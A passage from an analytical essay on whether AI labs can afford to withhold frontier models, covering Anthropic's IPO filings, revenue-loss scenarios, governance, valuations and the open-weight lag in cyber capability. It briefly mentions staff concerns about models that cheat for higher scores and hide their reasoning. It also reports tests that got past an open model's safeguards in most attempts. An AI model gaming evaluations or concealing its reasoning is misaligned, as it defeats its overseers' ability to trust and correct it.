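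Some people see a similar arrangement as a safety measure. The lab would keep the model and offer outsiders business or science products built on it, without broad access to its abilities, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). This would make misuse harder, since a product for designing enzymes needn't answer questions about breaking into a bank. It would also keep the model away from competitors.

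Kantrowitz considers the scenario unlikely. He expects it would "demolish" the labs' API revenue, and he quotes Sam Altman rejecting it. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," Altman said, calling the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". In December Altman told an Amazon cloud conference that OpenAI's next class of models would help people engineer and build new things, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

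Altman's statements are some evidence of OpenAI's intentions, though he had an obvious reason to reassure customers. They also don't commit the company to keep selling its best model to developers, since it could give everyone access to AI through ChatGPT instead. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite a general wish to release models.

### Why labs will probably keep selling

In the computing example, a lab saves money by not hiring researchers, but those savings don't give it cash to pay for data centers. Anthropic needs money from customers or investors to meet its computing commitments, and most of its revenue has come from metered use, which Kantrowitz expects a lab to lose.

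If Anthropic stopped selling new models while OpenAI continued, much of Anthropic's business would soon depend on models that customers normally replace within months. API customers wouldn't all leave at once, because the models they already use would still work.

Rivals might also release a comparable model anyway. The researchers who doubted that labs could keep an advantage private mentioned espionage, employees changing jobs and several labs making the same discovery. Labs can't see each other's unreleased models, so a lab could give up a year of sales to protect a lead it doesn't have. In an essay on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

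The argument for internal use is weakest where it assumes the model does what the lab wants. The employees in the Axios report were worried about models that cheat to get higher scores and hide their reasoning. A model like that is also a bad researcher, because people have to check whether its experiments worked. If checking takes a third of the $1 million of salary in the example, the advantage over selling access disappears, unless we also count fees and marketing. A lab can therefore expect to earn less from using a model internally when the safety reason for withholding it is more serious.

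### Mathematical proofs as a display

A lab can still show that it has the best model without selling it. On November 20, in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

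Mathematics suits this kind of display because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, which are unlikely to all share the same bug.

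A Lean check can still mislead if the code proves something slightly different from the intended theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separate checkers accepted the proof.

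Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. The checks included a broader result, the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions. On November 25, a team at Anthropic posted a 76,000-line version of the proof, about 220 times shorter, which passed as well.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it. Rubinstein's draft explanation runs to 265 pages and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and gave the real figure as 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved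 on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

OpenAI's results are harder to assess as a group. In October it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said the results without them could contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as verified discoveries.

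Even a verified proof is limited evidence about the model that helped find it. Alpöge chose the approach before Claude took over much of the work. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in an article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Labs also choose which results to publish, so the public doesn't know how many attempts failed. A model that can prove theorems also may not be much better than its predecessor at the work businesses pay for.

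Publishing a proof instead of releasing the model gives rivals far less material for distillation than an API would, because they can't put their own questions to the model. They still learn that the result is possible, which may encourage them to try something similar. The lab gets attention, and perhaps recruits and investors, without having to serve customers. But it gets no revenue, and customers impressed by the proof still have to choose among the models they can buy.

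## What investors pay for: Anthropic's prospectus and labs without products

Investors can't try a lab's unreleased model, so they have to judge the lab by other things, above all its sales. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic added third-quarter results on November 2, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. We can use the figures in these filings to better estimate what a six-month delay would cost. But investors have also put billions of dollars into labs that had nothing to sell.

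### The 80 percent from new models

Anthropic earned over 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue from model versions released in the six months to September 30, according to the disclosure quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for that quarter, so the new versions brought in at least $13.6 billion.

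Withholding the models would have cost Anthropic less than $13.6 billion, because customers would have spent some of that money on its older models. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a month from an old model and then releases a better one. Customers move $85 million of their spending to the new model and spend another $10 million on it. The lab now earns $110 million a month, of which $95 million, or 86 percent, comes from the new model. If it had withheld that model, it would have lost only the extra $10 million, or 9 percent of the $110 million.

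Now suppose that all the customers who switched to the new model would have left for a rival without it. The lab would have earned $15 million instead of $110 million, a loss of 86 percent. The share of revenue from new models is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from Anthropic's disclosure which case the company resembles.

The first case is probably closer, at least over a few months, for two reasons. Anthropic's figure covers every version it released in that period, including modest updates that customers adopt only because they are the latest. It also covers the whole range of models, and a lab that held back only its strongest would still have other new ones to sell.

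New versions can reduce what a customer pays. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer would have to run two thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. Many do, but a lab that postponed such a model would lose only the revenue from the extra use, minus what it kept by not lowering the cost of each task. Over a longer period the loss could exceed 80 percent, because customers who are happy with an older model may also leave once a rival offers a much better one.

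### What Anthropic told investors about delay

Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. The company called its safety work resource-intensive, said it had to divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety, and acknowledged that the returns on safety spending were unclear. It didn't disclose how much it spends on safety. Earlier in September, it had said that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

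According to thezvi, who published a close reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if they don't. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In his view, the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible.

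Anthropic had already incurred some costs. It disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). A headline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) refers to a month-long training pause. Like OpenAI's pauses, the delay postponed a future product and left existing ones on sale.

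The warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of what a company will do, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's description of its business is better evidence, since a company that planned to stop selling new models would have to tell investors. Anthropic told them to expect a steady supply of new models.

### Bills that come due anyway

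Press reports give very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend, mainly because they count different things. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of computing commitments that it couldn't cancel, according to Business Standard. The October filing puts the minimum for computing infrastructure over the next ten years at $518 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counts up to $807 billion, including contracts whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. The amended filing gives $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases.

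For a lab considering withholding a model, the amount it can cancel matters more than the total. Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the $518 billion, or roughly $414 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. That includes at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Some contracts are more flexible. For example, Anthropic can leave its lease with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

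Anthropic could survive a short delay much more easily than a long one, because most of the payments are due after the first year. Of the $895.4 billion, it owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The total is about $237 billion, more than three times what Anthropic owes in the first year.

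That leaves about $826 billion due in later years, which a cash reserve of this size cannot cover. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that Anthropic's annual revenue will have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. Anthropic can withstand missing six months of growth, but not giving up growth altogether.

### Estimating a six-month delay

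Suppose Anthropic had released no new models from October 2026 to March 2027. We know its third-quarter revenue, but to estimate the cost we also have to assume how fast that revenue would have grown with and without new models.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter. If it grew by 45 percent in each of the next two quarters, Anthropic would take in $24.6 billion and then $35.7 billion, or about $60.25 billion in total. Suppose Anthropic withheld its models while rivals kept releasing theirs, and its growth dropped to 15 percent a quarter. It would then take in $41.93 billion over the two quarters, $18.3 billion less. If rivals also withheld their models, customers couldn't find anything better elsewhere, and growth might drop only to 35 percent. Anthropic would then take in $53.81 billion, $6.4 billion less than if growth had stayed at 45 percent.

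A lab that withholds a model loses less profit than sales, because serving customers costs money. The table applies Anthropic's two margins from the first half of 2026, which were 85 percent after serving costs and 66 percent after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. It also varies the growth rates, which are all assumptions.

| Case | Quarterly growth with new models | Quarterly growth without | Sales lost | Profit lost at 85% | Profit lost at 66% |
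|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone withholding | 45% | 15% | $18.3 billion | $15.6 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Lone, loyal customers | 45% | 30% | $9.5 billion | $8.1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Lone, no growth at all | 45% | 0% | $26.3 billion | $22.4 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Joint withholding | 45% | 35% | $6.4 billion | $5.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Lone, slower market | 25% | 15% | $5.8 billion | $4.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
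| Joint, slower market | 25% | 20% | $2.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion |

The estimated cost to Anthropic of withholding alone ranges from $3.8 billion to $22.4 billion, and it depends far more on the growth rates than on the margin. The growth rates also determine how much of the loss is due to rivals. In the main case, joint withholding costs Anthropic about two thirds less than withholding alone, but that result follows directly from the chosen growth rates of 35 percent and 15 percent.

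Anthropic's third quarter is a rough check on the 15 percent. Revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Thezvi attributes this partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. People disliked several Opus models, Fable 5 had an unpopular data policy, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Revenue still grew by nearly half, which suggests that 15 percent may be too pessimistic for a delay of only six months.

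On the other hand, Anthropic released several new models during that rough patch, so six months without any could have been much worse. Quality may also have had little to do with the slowdown. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be nearing saturation. If so, new models would add less revenue, and the slower-market rows would be more realistic. The slowdown also looks milder in dollars than in percentages, since Anthropic added about $6.9 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

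The 85 percent margin holds only if Anthropic saves the cost of serving the customers it doesn't have. If the chips sit idle, it saves little more than the fees it would have paid its partners.

OnlyCFO proposes a much lower margin. Anthropic counts the cost of developing models as research, not as a cost of revenue, although its models now earn most of their money within months. If half of its research spending counted as a cost of revenue, its margin in the first half of 2026 would have been about 55.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, counting all of it would lower the margin to about 26 percent. The lower margin is useful for comparing Anthropic with an ordinary software company, which can sell the same program for years. But we shouldn't use it to estimate the cost of withholding a finished model, because withholding the model doesn't recover the cost of training it.

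The estimate's largest omission is the sales Anthropic might lose after the six-month delay. In the main case, Anthropic would end the delay with quarterly revenue of $22.4 billion instead of $35.7 billion. If growth returned to 45 percent but Anthropic never caught up, it would lose another $19.2 billion of sales in the next quarter alone, more than it lost during the whole delay. If the customers it had lost came back immediately for the new model, it would lose almost nothing more. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic could get enough chips, which were already scarce, to keep growing at 45 percent.

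### Whether the price follows the best model

Some analysts told Reuters that a leading lab wouldn't slow down alone, partly because AI labs' valuations can change with each release. Anthropic's valuation rose roughly eightfold in 14 months.

| Date | Valuation | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Funding round |
| December 2025 | Over $300 billion | Funding talks |
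| February 2026 | $380 billion | Funding round |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Funding round |
| Early October 2026 | About $2 trillion | Investors' expectations |
| Late October 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Investors' expectations |
| November 18, 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Offer price of $83 a share |
| November 19, 2026 | Just over $2 trillion | First trade, at $111.50 |

The November figures include shares that Anthropic hadn't yet issued, such as those for employees' stock options. The shares it had already issued were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

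Good models clearly helped in the long run. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 with winning Anthropic 32 percent of business use. OpenAI had 25 percent, down from half of the market in 2023. But the two Claude models had come out nine to 18 months before that report. Weber and Renbarger attributed the $183 billion valuation to revenue growth.

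In October 2026, investors cut their valuation of Anthropic by a quarter, even though it was selling Opus 5.5, which thezvi thought was clearly the best model available. They had just learned about the company's third quarter, which was almost over when Opus 5.5 came out. So they seem to have been reacting to sales, which reflected the quality of Anthropic's models over the summer. If that is typical, a lab that withholds a model may not see its valuation fall until the missing sales show up in its results.

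The slowdown came during a wider fall in technology shares, with investors worried that spending on AI was outpacing demand. Thezvi also notes that prediction markets implied a fall of only about 4 percent in Anthropic's value on the revenue news, since traders already knew that its models had been struggling.

The share price in the first days of trading didn't simply follow technical leadership either. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, then raised the price to $83 and sold about 980 million shares instead of 825 million. The shares opened 34 percent above $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), although Anthropic had no new model on sale that morning. The next day one of its mathematicians announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a highly visible sign of technical leadership. By November 24 the shares had fallen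 below $83.

We shouldn't read too much into either the jump or the fall. The shares on sale were only about 5 percent of the total including options, and most existing owners had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers set the price. Analysts also disagreed widely, with Morningstar estimating that a share was worth $92 and Melius Research expecting it to reach $155 within two years.

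Academic evidence on model releases and share prices mostly concerns companies that use AI. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang compared American companies by how much of their workers' work AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in the less exposed ones. This shows that a release can change what investors expect, but not how much of the gain goes to the lab that made the model, since OpenAI was private and had no share price to study.

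Investors in AI may dislike joint restraint too. AI shares fell sharply after Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down and the heads of rival companies agreed, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. But many of the AI companies then listed sell chips and data centers to the labs, and would lose orders if every lab slowed down, even if the labs themselves became safer investments.

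### Paying for 2028

A $2 trillion valuation would be almost 30 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. According to Dagens PS, its owners based their hopes for that valuation on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028.

That forecast allows for much slower growth than Anthropic had in 2026. If revenue grew by 15 percent every quarter from the third quarter of 2026, the rate assumed above for lone withholding, it would reach about $196 billion in 2028. So Anthropic could slow to that rate for six months and still meet the forecast if it kept growing at that pace afterwards. It would lose the chance of far exceeding the forecast, which some investors were probably paying for.

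A delay also makes investors wait longer for their profits. Suppose they want a return of 15 percent a year and six months of withholding pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by six months. The company would be worth about 6.7 percent less, which is $101 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is more than six times the profit lost during the delay in the main case. The figure would be much smaller if Anthropic caught up quickly, and larger if it permanently lost customers to a rival.

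The $101 billion would be a paper loss for shareholders. Anthropic itself would bear a cost only when it next sold shares, and it may not need to do so soon because it has just raised over $100 billion. Disappointing investors therefore does a lab less financial harm just after a large share sale than just before one.

### Labs with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and hoped this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave SSI $1 billion that September, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion.

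Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. That July it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion without having released anything. Murati planned to sell products fairly soon, though, and in October the company launched Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models to a customer's needs.

Investors in both labs were betting mainly on the founders. Such a bet can make sense even if it will probably fail. A 2.1 percent chance of becoming as valuable as Anthropic was at its offer price would make SSI worth about $32 billion today, even if it would otherwise be worth nothing. The chance would have to be higher in practice, because this calculation ignores the years of waiting and the shares that SSI would have to sell to other investors. The founders and their staff might also be worth a good deal to a larger company. Meta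 reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired Gross.

But a lab that depends on a few famous researchers is fragile. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Sutskever said in a November 2025 podcast interview that SSI might release something earlier than planned, partly because he saw value in letting the world see powerful AI. By early 2026 neither lab had released a frontier model of its own.

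These labs show that investors will fund research without sales, but only in limited amounts. Ekonomist reports that Anthropic spent $14.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.6 billion a month. The $3 billion that SSI had raised by April 2025 would have covered less than two months of spending at that rate. A small lab looking for a new method may not need so much computing, but one that trains and tests models as large as Anthropic's does.

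The labs' investors also knew what to expect. SSI told them at the start that it would have no revenue for years. Anthropic's shareholders invested after the company told them to expect a steady supply of new models. If it began to behave like SSI, they would probably sell their shares to more patient investors at a much lower price. SSI also had no customers to lose, so it avoided one of the main costs of withholding.

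### Who could overrule the founders

Anthropic's shareholders would have great difficulty forcing it to release a model. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three layers of protection.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore defend withholding a dangerous model as part of their job. Shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue over the balance if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Almost any large fund could meet that condition, but the suit would be unlikely to succeed because the law protects well-informed directors who have no personal interest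 in the decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

This status allows a lab to withhold a model but does not require it to. The same directors could argue that a quick release would speed up medical research, or that a safety-minded lab has to stay ahead of less careful ones, and a court would probably accept that too. Directors of ordinary American companies also have considerable freedom to give up profit now if they can point to a long-term benefit. The status makes a decision to withhold easier to defend, but many companies could defend one without it.

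Voting control matters more. Amodei and his six co-founders jointly control a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A hostile investor can't outvote them on those matters, however many ordinary shares it buys. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that this arrangement could limit investors' oversight and that Anthropic defends it as a way to reduce the risks of AI.

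Neither the founders nor the trust has to use this power to be cautious. Thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees considered unsafe, the trustees might not be able to stop them. The founders also own shares, so they would lose money by withholding a valuable model.

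On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it took to be confident they were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, adding that the listing had put the company in a stronger financial position. Anthropic did have more cash, and the voting structure gives him the power to keep his promise. But the promise was easy to make on a day when the shares rose by a third, and Anthropic had yet to face a long delay as a public company. Founder control also could not protect Anthropic from the government, which had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

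Business partners and lenders can put pressure on Anthropic even without votes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft billed the customers who supplied 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and all three supply its computing and sell competing models. If Anthropic had nothing new to offer, they could promote other models to the same customers. Anthropic also has to repay its lenders, whatever its directors think about safety. According to thezvi, its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so a long fall in revenue could make further borrowing expensive.

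Employees may be the hardest group to ignore. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and many own shares. Those who do could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading but had to keep most of the rest for months, so they would lose money if delaying a model lowered the share price. No class of shares can stop employees from leaving, and researchers can easily find other jobs, as the departures from Thinking Machines showed. Some employees might leave because Anthropic withheld a model, and others because it released one.

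## Open-weight models that follow the frontier

Shareholders can't make Anthropic release a model, but other developers can make its caution pointless by giving away a comparable one. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, typically a few months after an American lab starts selling an equally good one. As outsiders, they can remove the benefit of an agreement between the big labs. The time they need to catch up limits both how much a lab can achieve by withholding a model and how long it can afford to do so.

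### How far behind they are

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights, by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

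This is a lenient standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 percent of the time. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. Kimi might still count as having caught up, since its plausible range ran from 148 to 159. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

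Epoch gives two reasons why even its estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. The index also leaves out models that outsiders haven't been able to test widely, including some of the labs' best.

More recent figures, from a different index, vary widely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the release of a model's weights and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, was 64 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, so Kimi's short lag isn't clear evidence of a trend.

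Raschka's figures are also for the day of release, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by December 3. If a new open-weight leader came out every 60 days, each 64 days behind on release, the average lag over time would be about 94 days. This is one reason Epoch's daily average and Raschka's release-day figures shouldn't go on the same graph.

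Customers also can't tell from a lag in months how much better the best closed model is. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Labs have restricted models mainly because the models are good at hacking, so open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity matters more here than their lag in general ability. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

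The lower end of that range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier even when it was released. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range suggests.

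AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

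The lag didn't keep shrinking after July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, reports that GLM-5.3, the next version, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

### When an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview

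The best candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. The table gives Z.ai's results, which nobody had independently verified at the time, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The scores for Mythos Preview come from other testers.

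| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% | 57.2% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 | No figure |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 | No figure |

GLM-5.3 was clearly behind Mythos 5 at writing attacks but close to Mythos Preview on the two tests where they can be compared, CyberGym and ExploitBench. Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's CyberGym score. The ExploitBench score is from CAISI's version of the test, according to a social media post quoted in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Different testers give models different tools and amounts of time, so a three-point gap between their results means little. GLM-5.3's improvement over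 earlier open-weight models looks more substantial, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent when CAISI tested it.

Anthropic conceded the point on September 29, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". The company had a commercial interest in presenting a cheap rival as dangerous, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how good that rival was.

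Z.ai released the weights in late August, after two weeks of evaluation with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That was a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about six months after Anthropic's staff started using it. Barry's estimate of the lag is longer, at six or seven months. Counting back from late August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with it on Epoch's index.

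GPT-5.5 had arguably matched Mythos Preview much earlier, 16 days after the announcement, but it had safeguards and OpenAI could ban users. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. An attacker who needed a model without effective safeguards therefore had to wait months for a substitute.

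Open-weight developers sometimes withhold weights too, as Z.ai did for two weeks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was, to the best of their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). But two weeks is short, and Z.ai can't withdraw the released copies if its evaluation missed something.

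Two tests from November suggest that the gap stayed fairly narrow. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had models break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of the goals and a DeepSeek model 73 percent, Mediafax reports. The gap was wider on the harder of the two scenarios, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's.

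In the other test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. This is weaker evidence about withheld models because A Security, the firm that ran the test, didn't include any of Anthropic's models. A Security also gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate and ran every model inside its own four-agent system, which is easier than planning an attack alone.

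### Distillation and other ways to catch up

To distill a model, a rival needs a large collection of the model's answers. These can include long records of how the model worked through a programming job, which are more useful than the finished program. The rival can't collect any of this if the lab keeps the model private.

Distillation can be cheap for the copier. At Fable 5's launch price, $10 million would have bought 200 billion tokens of answers. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, which works out to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months. Customers break the terms in other ways too, so only part of that can have come from labs copying its models. But 1 percent of the lower figure, about $17 million, would have bought about 340 billion tokens at the launch price.

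Withholding Mythos Preview removed one source of such answers, but rivals soon had others, including GPT-5.5. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on CyberGym, 1.3 points below Mythos Preview. In another test, with 898 real software flaws, Mythos Preview produced 157 of the intended attacks and GPT-5.5 120, though GPT-5.5 did better against operating-system kernels. GPT-5.5's safeguards would have made it harder to collect examples of hacking, but not of ordinary programming.

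Training a model to program may be enough to teach it to hack. According to KrASIA, Z.ai described GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities", meaning that its hacking skill came largely as a side effect. If that is right, a lab that sells a guarded version of a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, still gives rivals much of what they need to build one that can hack.

Rivals can also improve their models without training them on a stronger model's answers. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and credits the improvement to longer post-training. According to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), the company built simulations of developers' computers, had AI agents invent programming tasks on them, and rewarded the model for solving the tasks. It used two open-source tools, slime and SAO, for part of the work. Training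 with rewards works well for programming and for many attacks on software because a computer can check whether the code runs or the attack succeeds, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model to supply the right answer.

Withholding a model can't stop rivals from following with open-weight models, and announcing it may even encourage them. Z.ai knew in advance what was possible, as did the students who copied GPT-2.

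Z.ai's account doesn't rule out distillation, because a lab that had broken a competitor's terms would probably not say so. Z.ai could have distilled GPT-5.5 from April, or Fable 5 during the six weeks before it announced GLM-5.3. The public evidence doesn't show how much each route contributed, or how soon GLM-5.3 would have appeared if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview from the start.

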